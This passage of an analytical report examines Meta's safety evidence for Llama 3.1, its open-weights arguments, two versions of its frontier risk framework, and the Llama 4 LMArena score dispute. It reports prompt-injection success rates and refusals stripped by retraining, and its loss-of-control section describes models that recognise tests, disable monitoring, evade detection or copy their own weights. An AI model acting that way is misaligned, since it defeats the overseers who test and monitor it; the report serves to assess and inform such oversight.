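The chemical and biological study was the more careful of the two. Each plan had to cover obtaining an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Teams with the model could use it to search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Such studies often test a model with fewer tools than a real user would have, and this setup helps avoid that problem. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans on accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. They used the Delphi method, in which experts revise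 their judgments over several rounds, to reduce differences between raters. Meta then combined the scores for each stage into one overall score.

Comparing both groups with people who had only the internet was also right for a release decision, because a model that repeats what a search engine already provides adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. Meta assessed this marginal risk and judged that there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of biological or chemical attacks. But the paper's account of the studies doesn't include a score that would have stopped the release, so readers can't tell how much uplift Meta would have accepted.

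### What "no significant uplift" can show

Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. A result that isn't significant may mean that the model doesn't help, or that the study was too small to detect the help. To tell which, readers need the estimated effect and its margin of error, but Meta reported neither figure for the two studies.

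A rough calculation suggests that the cyberattack study could reliably detect only large improvements. Suppose that 30% of participants complete a given phase of the attack in one challenge but not in the other. The standard error of the change in the completion rate, a measure of how much chance alone would move it, is then about √(0.3/n), where n is the number of people. This is 10 percentage points for the 31 novices and 7 points for all 62 participants. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% threshold, the model would have to raise the completion rate by about 26 points among novices, or 19 points overall. If Llama 3 had raised the novices' rate from 20% to 35%, the study would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing it.

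The order of the challenges also adds uncertainty, because everyone worked without the model first. Practice should have improved their results in the second challenge and made the model look more helpful than it was, so finding no uplift is somewhat reassuring. But if people were tired by then, or the second challenge was slightly harder, the model's help could have gone unnoticed. Having half the participants start with the model, and swapping the challenges between groups, would have separated these effects.

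For the chemical and biological study, readers can't do the same calculation because Meta didn't give the number of teams. The smallest difference that a study of two separate groups has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, where n is the number of teams in each group and the standard deviation measures how much scores vary from team to team. This comes to 1.25 standard deviations with 10 teams in each group, a very large effect, and 0.56 with 50, which is still moderate. Meta wrote that a preliminary study and a power analysis, a calculation of this kind, had shown that its sample was large enough, but it didn't say what size of uplift the sample could detect.

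Meta also reported no uplift when it analyzed the chemical and biological scenarios separately, or the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models separately. These results are weaker evidence than the overall result, because splitting the teams into halves makes the smallest detectable difference about 1.4 times larger. Each subgroup analysis could therefore have missed an effect that the full study would have found.

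Using an average score is another limitation, because the average can stay the same while a few teams improve a lot, and a catastrophe requires only one successful team. A plan written in six hours is also an imperfect substitute for months of laboratory work. A model might help more with practical problems that arise over months, or its help with a written plan might be worthless in a laboratory.

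The biggest omission for an open-weight model is probably a test of altered copies. The account of the two studies doesn't mention any version with its refusals trained away. If the model refused to help some teams, the results would reflect those refusals as well as the model's knowledge, and would be weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from it.

Meta's automated tests of hacking ability filled some of the gaps. Meta had the two larger models attempt a ransomware attack on their own against a computer with known vulnerabilities. They mapped the network well but never got in, in 20 attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model and 23 by the largest. A record of no successes in 23 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%. On puzzles that required finding and exploiting software flaws, Llama 3 did no better than tools that don't use a language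 model.

Other tests gave less reassuring results or provided only weak evidence. The largest model complied with 10.4% of malicious requests to run code, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, succeeded against the largest model in 21.7% of attempts. Meta also tested spear phishing, which uses personalized messages to trick a target into compromising their own security. The 70-billion-parameter model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the largest model in 14%, but these percentages may not predict how real people would respond, because one copy of Llama 3 70B played the victim and another judged the result.

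The two studies and the automated tests make it unlikely that Llama 3.1 greatly increased ordinary people's ability to carry out attacks, but they can't rule out a moderate benefit, particularly for a small number of capable users. Meta had much better evidence for this release than for LLaMA or Llama 2, but a stricter standard would also have required it to publish the margins of error.

Alongside Llama 3.1, Meta released Llama Guard 3, a smaller model that screens requests and answers. In Meta's English tests of everyday misuse, screening both reduced rule-breaking by 86% but doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests. With this filter, Meta found Llama 3.1 405B at least as safe as two competing systems on its internal tests in each supported language. People who download the weights can leave the filter out, so the results for the model alone are more relevant to an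 open release. Without the filter, the model broke the rules significantly less often than a competing open model but refused more harmless requests. Meta did not name the competitors because outsiders could not repeat the tests.

### Zuckerberg's case for open models

When Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg published a letter defending open AI. In a post the same day, Meta argued that openness benefits the public by letting more people use the technology, making power less concentrated, and making AI safer (reproduced in part in Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That 'Open Source AI' Is The Path Forward*, 2024). Zuckerberg also had a business reason. Meta had already argued much of this in the *Llama 2* paper and in testimony by Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023).

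The simplest argument for publishing a large model's weights is access, because it spares others the expense of training one. *Llama 2* argued that this lets small businesses build products they couldn't otherwise afford. Mark Warner, the committee's chair, said a White House official had credited releases like LLaMA with cutting the cost of building a language model to a small fraction of what it had been.

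Criminals benefit from the same savings. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had long supported open source, told the July hearing that as models improve, people will need less expertise and computing power to misuse them. Manning thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had built anti-spam systems and now ran an open-model company, said that spammers already had much cheaper methods than language models. These replies work well for spam and petty fraud, where the model adds little and the police can deal with individual cases. They are weaker for rare, severe crimes such as a biological attack, because punishing the attacker afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

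On concentration of power, Zuckerberg had unlikely allies in Blumenthal and Hawley, who had warned in their letter that closed models might strengthen the companies that already dominated the industry. Amodei disputed whether this argument applied to Meta's releases, saying that open source usually means small groups of developers improving one another's work, whereas these models came from very large companies that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

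Both sides are partly right. Developers who downloaded Llama could keep it and change it whatever Meta did later, but they could not make its successor and depended on Meta to release one. When Meta kept Muse Spark on its own servers in April 2026, developers still had Llama 4 but had to look to other model makers for newer weights.

The claim that openness makes AI safer rests on a comparison with software. LeCun told senators that open-source programs had won out as the infrastructure of the internet because they were more secure and easier to adapt. When more people examine a system, someone is more likely to find a flaw and fix it.

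For language models, the second half of that process often fails, because a developer can't correct the copies people have already downloaded. Amodei raised this objection at the July hearing. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accepted LeCun's comparison for basic internet protocols but doubted that it held for specific, powerful models. Warner compared talk of democratizing access to the early days of social media, when companies promised to work out safeguards later and, in his view, never did.

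LeCun replied that the models released so far were like infrastructure, and not very useful until someone adapted them for a purpose. That was a claim about how capable the models were in 2023. Amodei, too, had no serious objection to open models of small or medium size. They disagreed mostly about how soon open models would become dangerous. Answering that requires test results rather than a comparison with the internet or, as Bengio preferred, with nuclear weapons. If Meta's uplift studies were sound, they supported releasing Llama 3.1 but did not show whether its successors would be safe to release.

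Zuckerberg's business argument for open models was about Meta's dependence on competitors' platforms, not safety. Meta's services reach many people through Apple's devices, and *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* (Shibu, 2024) reports that he called the experience of building on a rival's closed platform a "major reason" for supporting open AI. If open models became the industry standard, no competitor could put Meta in that position again.

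This motive helps explain why Meta published its best model when it had almost caught up. Meta expected to gain from other people building on Llama, and a better model would attract more of them. A company that gave away weights only because they were worth little would have become more reluctant as its models improved. But if Meta came to expect more money from selling access than from setting a standard, the same business reasoning would favor closing its models, even if the risk of publishing them had not changed.

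### Open weights and foreign militaries

Open release also raised a national security concern, because Meta could not stop anyone who had already downloaded Llama from using it. At the September 2023 hearing, Warner asked whether China's military and intelligence services would learn from models that American companies published. Ding answered that because OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself, it could block Chinese developers and still let researchers experiment through an API.

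LeCun argued that openness would help the United States more than its adversaries, because American researchers and companies would build on open models faster. Ding's research gave this some support. Ding counted 159 American universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 29 in China, and found that new technologies spread more slowly through China's economy.

That evidence concerns a whole economy, however, and a military can benefit from a model even if the rest of the country doesn't adopt it. Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, said a government doesn't need the most advanced system to start relying on one for its decisions. He feared that a flawed model might lead an authoritarian leader to think the time was right to invade. On this view, even a second-rate open model could do harm, perhaps as much through its errors as through its abilities.

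How much Llama helped China depended on what other models were available. Ding testified in 2023 that Chinese models still performed worse than ChatGPT, even on prompts in Chinese, and Llama 2 was then one of the strongest models anyone could download. By the time Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a better model, so withholding Meta's weights would have denied Chinese users very little.

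## What does Meta's safety framework commit it to?

Until February 2025, Meta had no published policy on when a model would be too dangerous to release. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris the following February, to show they were keeping these promises. Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February, about a week before that deadline.

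Fourteen months later, Meta replaced this first version (1.1) with version 2, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it called "significantly updated and more rigorous". Most of the changes make the framework stricter, particularly for a company that is behind its rivals. But Meta also removed the words "stop development" from the framework's prescribed response to the highest level of risk.

### From a catastrophe to a release decision

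Both versions of the framework start with the disasters Meta wants to prevent, because these change less over time than models' abilities. Version 1.1 listed six catastrophic outcomes, three involving hacking and fraud and three involving chemical and biological weapons. One of the six was the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. To be listed, an outcome had to be plausible, devastating on a large scale, impossible to bring about with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

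For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, or ways a model could help bring it about. In one scenario for the weapons outcome, a small group with little training learns enough science to succeed at complex chemical or biological work. Meta lists the capabilities a model would need to help them, including graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level skill in the relevant specialty, and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert.

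Meta tests for these capabilities first, since a model that lacks them probably can't contribute to the scenario. If the model has them, Meta runs slower, more realistic studies, such as expert red-teaming or an uplift study. Meta then uses the results to assign the model one of three risk levels, each with a required response.

| Level | Test in version 1.1 | Response in version 1.1 | Test in version 2 | Response in version 2 |
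|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | Further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario | Deploy only with mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
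| Moderate (version 2: moderate or lower) | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | The model has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute | Deploy |

In the change log for version 2, Meta said "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" at both the high and critical levels. That overstates the change at the high level, where version 1.1 already used significant uplift. The change is bigger at the critical level. A model uniquely enables an outcome if it is the essential controlling factor, and substantially contributes to it if it is a material factor, which is a much easier test to meet. A model that meets the easier test can now be rated critical if the danger arises before release, for example because thieves could steal the weights or the model could act on its own inside the company. If the danger comes only from releasing the model, meeting that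 test still makes it high, not critical.

Version 2 also makes it clearer that Meta assigns the risk level before counting safeguards. Meta typically tests a copy of the model without safeguards, so that refusing dangerous requests doesn't lower the model's rating. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* follows this approach, defining high risk by what a model's capabilities could contribute. Under version 1.1 of the framework, Meta assigned the critical level only after concluding that it could not mitigate the risk further, which left more room to count safeguards before choosing a rating.

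### Which models the rules cover

Version 1.1 of the framework applied only to frontier models, which it described in two different ways. The introduction included models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, while the glossary included only those that exceed them. Llama 3.1, the closest Meta had come to the frontier by then, arguably met the first description but not the second. Llama 4 Maverick, released two months after the framework, was well short of the frontier, so on a plain reading the framework did not apply to it.

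So the further Meta fell behind, the less it had promised about its models. This is partly reasonable, because a weaker model usually adds less danger. But a model that is behind overall can still be strong in biology. It can also be the first downloadable model with an ability that rivals offer only on their own servers, with filters and monitoring.

Version 2 covers a new or substantially modified general-purpose model if it meets any of these conditions:

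- It is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or than the most advanced models from any developer, in any of the framework's risk areas.
- It is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario without safeguards.
- Meta used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.

Because the comparison is with Meta's existing models, Meta must now apply its framework whenever it makes progress in one of these areas, even if it is far behind the leaders. Of all the changes, this one does the most to prevent Meta from being exempt when it falls behind.

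### What Meta compares a model with

Version 1.1 gave a company that was behind its rivals a second advantage. Under its glossary, a model reached the critical level only if the threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If a rival's model could enable the same scenario, Meta's could not be critical, however dangerous it was. The requirement that an outcome be impossible with existing tools had a similar effect, because those tools included other companies' AI.

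In version 2, Meta dropped the phrase about a particular model. An outcome now qualifies if people could not bring it about with existing resources "but without access to general-purpose AI". Meta used to ask whether a model made cyberattacks much cheaper than hiring criminals on the black market. It now asks whether the model makes them cheaper or faster than they would be without frontier AI.

However, both versions define an uplift study the same way, with a comparison group that may use textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Which of these the group uses can determine the result. Suppose untrained people complete 20% of the steps in a dangerous task using the internet, 35% using a rival's open-weight model, and 37% using Meta's. Meta's model adds 17 percentage points over the internet but only 2 over the rival's model, so it could be high risk on the first comparison and moderate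 on the second.

Both comparisons are useful. The first shows how much danger would remain if the rival withdrew its model or strengthened its safeguards, and it doesn't become more lenient each time another company releases a model. The second measures the release's marginal risk. In version 2, Meta uses the first comparison to choose which outcomes to study but allows the second when measuring how much a model contributes to them.

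### From "stop development" to "acceptable levels"

The stop rule in version 1.1 worked more like a pause, which Meta could end in two ways. If a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta would halt development while it tried to reduce the risk and looked for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found a barrier, it would add new threat scenarios to the framework and reassess the model, which could lower its rating to high. Otherwise, development would stay paused until Meta identified adequate mitigations.

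The corresponding entry in version 2 permits development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Neither the table nor the glossary defines "acceptable", so Meta can decide what the word means after seeing the results. Version 1.1's similarly vague aim was to keep risks "tolerable", but its stop rule didn't depend on that word.

The text below the table in version 2 is stricter. In it, Meta promises to continue development only after it has completed its risk assessments and has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also acknowledges that the necessary limits on access to the weights would be incompatible with active development, which requires a larger team to work with the model. Following this passage would therefore mean stopping work. The conditions for resuming are firmer than in version 1.1, because Meta would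 have to implement and validate safeguards rather than just identify them.

Version 2 is therefore looser if Meta follows the table and tighter if it follows the text. A company under pressure to catch up has a reason to prefer the table. The vaguer wording is the more serious problem because it applies to the most dangerous models, and Meta could have fixed it by using "moderate or lower" in both places.

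The security rules also became less specific. Version 1.1 restricted access to a small number of experts at the critical level and to a core research team at the high level. Under version 2, Meta will "initiate protocols for heightened access controls" at both levels, but it doesn't specify who keeps access. In both versions, Meta has to protect models at the critical level only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The high level has no such exception, although theft would matter less there.

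### Broader threats and the first numbers

The threat scenarios themselves mostly became broader.

| Outcome | Version 1.1 | Version 2 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at a large organization | Fully automated attack on a fully patched network with state-of-the-art defences | Attack on a network with defences typical of its kind, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Covers easier targets but adds a minimum level of harm |
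| Use of unknown software flaws | Popular software with best-practice protections | Any popular software, with the same minimum level of harm | Same as above |
| Large-scale fraud | Scams automated from start to finish | Scams greatly expanded by automating some or all of the steps | Broader |
| Medium-impact weapons for less skilled people | Success at complex chemical and biological work, or at laboratory protocols | Success at complex chemical or biological work, or making a low-impact attack worse | Mostly broader |
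| High-impact weapons for skilled groups | Biological weapons | Biological or chemical weapons | Broader |
| New kinds of biological weapon | Faster development by a group with extensive resources | The same | None |

Meta also began to set numerical thresholds for its tests in version 2. In version 1.1, it had argued that the science of evaluation was too immature for fixed numerical limits, and left the judgment to experts and senior managers. For the first two cyber outcomes, Meta now starts by testing the model on simple hacking puzzles. If the model's pass@10 score, the probability of solving a puzzle at least once in ten tries, is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower.

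A model that fails most of its attempts can still meet this trigger for further testing. If the puzzles are equally hard and the model solves each with probability p on each independent try, its pass@10 score is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so a score of 75% requires a p of only about 13%.

A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally high risk, and Meta must finish harder tests before deploying it as planned. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model carries out a full break-in of a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software. One success in ten tries can be enough. The provisional rating is among the best rules in version 2 because it delays a release when testing is unfinished.

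The biological limits are more lenient. Meta's example uses BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could support the development of biological weapons. A model with safeguards must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in normal use, and at least 40% of the time under each of a typical set of attacks. Meta may raise these limits for more dangerous models or deployments, and it also requires strong evidence that safeguards reduce the overall risk to moderate or lower. But a model could give unsafe answers to 60% of these questions under attack and still meet the example limits, which is hard to reconcile with the "reliable refusal" that Meta says it needs to see.

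### Loss of control

In version 1.1, Meta mentioned deceptive models and automated AI research only as complications for its tests. Version 2 added loss of control as a third risk area. Meta defines this as people losing, and not being able to feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world.

Meta concentrates on two failures that many paths to disaster have in common, rather than trying to list every disaster that could follow. In the first, developers can no longer judge a model's safety before deploying it, either because new abilities appear faster than developers can test them or because the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In the second, developers can no longer monitor a model in use, because it disables the monitoring system or learns to avoid detection.

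Testing again has two stages. Meta first checks for basic abilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or secretly pursuing a side task without doing the main task noticeably worse. A model with any of these abilities goes on to harder tests. For example, Meta checks whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer improving AI at Meta, or recognize tests and change its behavior without being caught.

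Meta also sets example limits on a model's tendencies. A model with the basic abilities should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the second score is the share of trials in which the model misbehaves, a model could misbehave in half of them and still meet the limit. Having these numbers is better than having none, because outsiders can see how weak they are and argue for stricter ones.

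One of Meta's measures of whether AI progress is speeding up may favor a developer that is behind. Meta checks whether models master benchmarks in several fields within six months of each benchmark's publication. A model that reaches the same level a few months after its rivals could miss the cutoff, even if it is just as capable of research. Meta can also rely on the direct test of research work, which doesn't have this problem.

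Meta discusses AI systems that copy their own weights to other computers or gain money and computing power for themselves, but it sets no thresholds for these dangers because it considers the methods for assessing them too immature. It also sets no threshold for nuclear weapons, because it thinks the main obstacle to building one is obtaining the material, not the knowledge. Even so, adding a threshold for loss of control tightened the framework, since version 1.1 had none.

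### Who decides, and what the public learns

Under version 1.1, an unnamed "leadership team" could request more tests, require more mitigations or approve a release. Under version 2, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk set a model's risk level together. One passage allows either of them to approve deployment, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval.

Naming these roles makes it easier to hold someone accountable, but it doesn't make the decision independent. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also promotes Meta's models, as he did with Muse Wonder. The director of alignment and risk supports him and reports to him. Other staff review launches and check compliance, and Meta's board oversees the process. The framework gives no outside body the power to block a release.

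The new procedure for internal complaints has a similar weakness. Employees will be able to report violations confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect those who report in good faith from retaliation. But all reports ultimately go to the internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director, so a complaint about either of these two officials would also reach that official.

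Meta's commitments on publication improved more. In version 1.1, Meta said it planned to keep sharing information through model cards, research papers and guides, but it did not promise to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk tests. Version 2 requires a preparedness report for every frontier model release, open or closed. Each report must cover the risk assessment, test results, mitigations and reasons for the release decision. Meta must also describe how much access testers had, report undesirable behavior that training encouraged, and disclose known reasons why test results might not carry over to real use.

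Meta's promise to publish reports has limits. Meta may remove trade secrets, though it must explain its redactions as far as it safely can. Minor updates to a model don't need a new report. After a preliminary assessment, Meta can try a model on a small percentage of users before a full release, and cover that trial in the later report. It promises to publish reports "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline.

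Meta also promises to update a report promptly when a change, such as moving a model from closed to open release, materially alters its assessment. It applies the framework to internal use of its models too, but those reports go to "relevant authorities" where appropriate and not necessarily to the public.

Meta also dropped its stated intention to keep releasing models openly, which had appeared in version 1.1. In version 2, Meta still describes the benefits of sharing weights, but says only that it may share them in a way consistent with the framework.

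### One dangerous model under both versions

A hypothetical case shows how much these changes matter. Suppose Meta trains a model that is six months behind the frontier but better at biology than any earlier Meta model. In an uplift study, untrained people get further in planning a biological weapon with the model than with the internet alone. The margin of error is wide, so the true benefit may be trivial or substantial. Meta wants to offer the model in its app and publish the weights three months later.

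| Question | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework apply? | Probably not, as the model is behind the frontier | Yes, as it is better at biology than Meta's earlier models |
| What is its risk level without safeguards? | If Meta applies the framework anyway, senior managers judge whether the uplift is significant | High, if Meta can't rule out a substantial contribution |
| Can Meta offer it in the app? | Yes, if Meta judges that mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate | Yes, if safeguards withstand realistic attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
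| Can Meta publish the weights? | Unclear, with no stated test against people who retrain the model | Not if retraining removes the safeguards and the risk is still high |

Meta could probably release the closed version under either framework. Suppose that with refusal training and filters, the model refuses 85 of 100 dangerous questions asked plainly, and 45 under the most effective attack. Both results pass Meta's example limits of 80% and 40%. Under version 2, Meta would still have to show that the 55 questions answered under attack don't amount to a substantial contribution, and explain its reasoning in a preparedness report. Version 1.1 had no comparable limit or promise to publish.

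The two versions differ more in how they treat the weights. In version 1.1, Meta promised to consider how it would release a model and what tools people could add to it. A cautious manager could conclude that the safeguards would not last. But version 1.1 also listed mitigations that Meta can't enforce on downloaded weights, such as filtering misuse and blocking certain countries. It did not mention testing altered copies of a model, so a less cautious manager could rely on test results from the app.

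Under version 2, Meta must consider attackers who can train the model further. It must also train a copy on the dangerous subject to estimate the most the model could do. Suppose a few hundred steps of training reduce refusals from 85 in 100 to 3, which is realistic given the weak resistance that Casper and colleagues reported. The model then fails the 40% limit by a wide margin, and Meta cannot publish the weights.

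Meta would have two ways to publish the weights anyway. It could filter the training data to build a version without the dangerous knowledge, which would make the model itself safer. Or it could compare the model with open-weight models from other developers and conclude that it adds little risk. The second option takes almost no effort and is easier to use the further Meta is behind.

Muse Spark, Meta's first model under version 2, went through the part of this process that covers closed releases. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta assessed the model's chemical and biological capabilities as likely high risk before safeguards. It released the model on its own servers one day after the date on version 2.

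### Does version 2 answer the early criticism?

Early critics of version 1.1 said that its thresholds seemed very high, particularly for cyberattacks, and that Meta had said little about its tests and mitigations. Version 2 partly addresses the first complaint. Meta no longer assumes a target with the best available defences, and a single success on a realistic test can make a model high risk. But the new requirement of large-scale casualties or significant financial loss makes the thresholds harder to meet, and Meta doesn't say how large a loss counts as significant.

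Version 2 better answers the complaint about testing because it includes test procedures and some pass marks. Readers of version 1.1 couldn't tell what test result would concern Meta. Version 2 also describes mitigations more specifically, with separate requirements for closed and open models. But many of its numbers are only examples, and Meta can change them.

Another objection was that Meta could always avoid stopping development. A model was critical only if Meta couldn't mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so Meta could propose a narrower deployment, or point to safeguards strict enough to make the model safe but much less useful. Version 2 keeps that phrase, so Meta could still move a model out of the critical level by planning to keep it on its own servers instead of publishing the weights. That can be reasonable, since the closed release may be safer. The new test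 for dangers during development partly addresses the objection, because narrowing the release doesn't remove dangers inside the company.

The last objection was that the framework measures uplift against existing AI models. Version 2 still does, so the objection stands, and it matters more now that other developers' open-weight models are often stronger than Meta's.

### The framework behind Muse Spark Open

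By October 2026, Meta had renamed the policy again, to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. When it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, Meta said it had evaluated the model under this framework and that the model met the thresholds for release. It also said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own.

A search did not find the text of this framework, although Meta may well have published it. It is therefore unclear whether the rules changed along with the name, and in particular whether Meta kept the requirement to test open-weight models against people who retrain them. If it did, meeting the thresholds means that Muse Spark Open stayed at moderate risk or lower even after attempts to remove its safeguards. If Meta weakened or dropped that requirement, its statement that the model meets the thresholds could depend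 on refusals that users can remove by retraining the model.

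## What happened when Llama 4 was released?

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, 5 April 2025, two months after publishing its first safety framework. At the time, Meta was about seven months behind the leading models. It advertised a score that put Llama 4 second on the LMArena leaderboard, but within days testers worked out that the score came from a version they could not download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd. The launch announcement also left out most of the safety evidence Meta had given for Llama 3.

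### The advertised score and the downloadable model

Meta published the weights of two models, Scout, with 109 billion parameters, and Maverick, with 400 billion. Each uses only 17 billion at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run it. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta wrote that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI.

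Two points later in the same list, Meta invited readers to download Maverick but did not say that the download was a different model from the one with the score. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta described the ranked version as optimized for "conversationality" and that its name on LMArena included the word "Experimental". A careful reader could have guessed from these details that the ranked version was special, but not that it was unavailable.

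In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Lambert noted that the model behaved very differently on LMArena than on other services, even with Meta's recommended instructions. He called the ranked results "fake", which goes too far. Real people had voted for the answers, although Meta had not released the model that wrote them.

LMArena responded within three days, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to change its rules and to rank the downloadable version, and it released more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on. In these, the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama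 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena can adjust its ratings for the length and formatting of answers, which moved the experimental version from second place to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April, so length and formatting probably don't explain most of the gap between the two versions. Either Meta's tuning also changed the content and tone of the answers, or the adjustment accounts for only part of the effect of style.

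According to AINews, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the ranked model was a chat-optimized version the company had experimented with, and that developers could now customize the open model. Heise adds that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. This is a reasonable defence of entering the model in the ranking, but not of the launch post, which cited the score as evidence that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost. Anyone who acted on that claim would have been running a different model from the one ranked.

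Less than four weeks after the launch, Zuckerberg played down the ranking. In remarks that Willison quoted on 1 May, he said benchmarks such as LMArena's are often skewed toward uses that are "not actually what any normal person does in your product", and that Meta tried to follow what people valued in its own products instead. That may be sensible, but Meta had made its LMArena score one of the main points of the launch.

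### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to LMArena enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. LMArena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and online games. It finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once, which is fairer than counting wins because a model could win often by facing weak opponents. If model A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, A will be rated above C even if voters have never compared the two directly.

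The difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate. If one model is rated d points above another, it should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%.

A leaderboard from 18 May 2025 allows an estimate of the gap between the two versions of Maverick. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Tencent, reproduces the top 37 entries. The last is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1287 points, and none of the 37 came from Meta. The downloadable Maverick therefore probably scored no more than 1287, at least 130 points below the 1417 advertised for the experimental version. By the formula, voters would have preferred the experimental version at least 68% of the time. These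 figures are approximate because LMArena recalculates its ratings as votes arrive and the two scores are six weeks apart.

A gap of 130 points is large. It was about the distance between first place and 21st on the May leaderboard. But ranks can exaggerate small differences, because many models have similar ratings. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, ranked 19th, would beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked 37th, only about 55% of the time.

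Several of the models ranked above Maverick in May had open weights. They included Google's Gemma 3 12B, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters as Maverick, and a version of Meta's own Llama 3.3 that Nvidia had modified.

LMArena, however, measures what its voters like, which can differ from what a model can do. The Decoder pointed out that in April even older Qwen models ranked above widely used Anthropic models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of the 101 it tracked at the time of release. Maverick's second place on LMArena clearly overstated its general capability, and 32nd place may have understated it.

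### Private tests of many versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a second complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accusing LMArena of letting a few companies test many unreleased models in private and publish only the best result. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had entered its own models on LMArena.

The researchers combined several sources covering about 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To count private models, they collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded how the models identified themselves. They attributed 27 anonymous models to Meta, all from March, just before Llama 4 launched. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Including a separate LMArena ranking for models that interpret images raised Meta's total to 43. The abstract of the version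 published at the NeurIPS conference keeps the figure of 27 but refers to "one provider" instead of Meta.

Testing many versions of a model and reporting the best result can raise its score even if no version is better than the others, because every measured rating includes some luck. Suppose a company enters identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1300, and each copy is equally likely to be measured at 1290 or 1310. A single copy averages 1300. With two copies, the better result averages 1305, because there is only a one-in-four chance that both are measured at 1290. With five copies, the best result averages just over 1309, so the company can report a gain of about nine points without improving the model.

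Real measurement errors vary more smoothly, and they shrink as votes accumulate. On the May leaderboard, a model with about 2,800 votes had a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. In a test that Singh and colleagues ran on the site, the margins were closer to 21. If the errors follow a bell curve, picking the best of several equally good versions raises the reported rating by these amounts on average:

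| Equally good versions tested | Gain with an 11-point margin | Gain with a 21-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 16 |
| 27 | 11 | 21 |
| 50 | 13 | 24 |

Singh and colleagues estimated much larger gains using a simulation, but their figures were inconsistent. In their summary of findings, 10 versions add about 100 points, but in their main text, 20 versions add only about 50. The gain depends on how much the versions' ratings vary. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while 100 points from 10 versions implies about 65.

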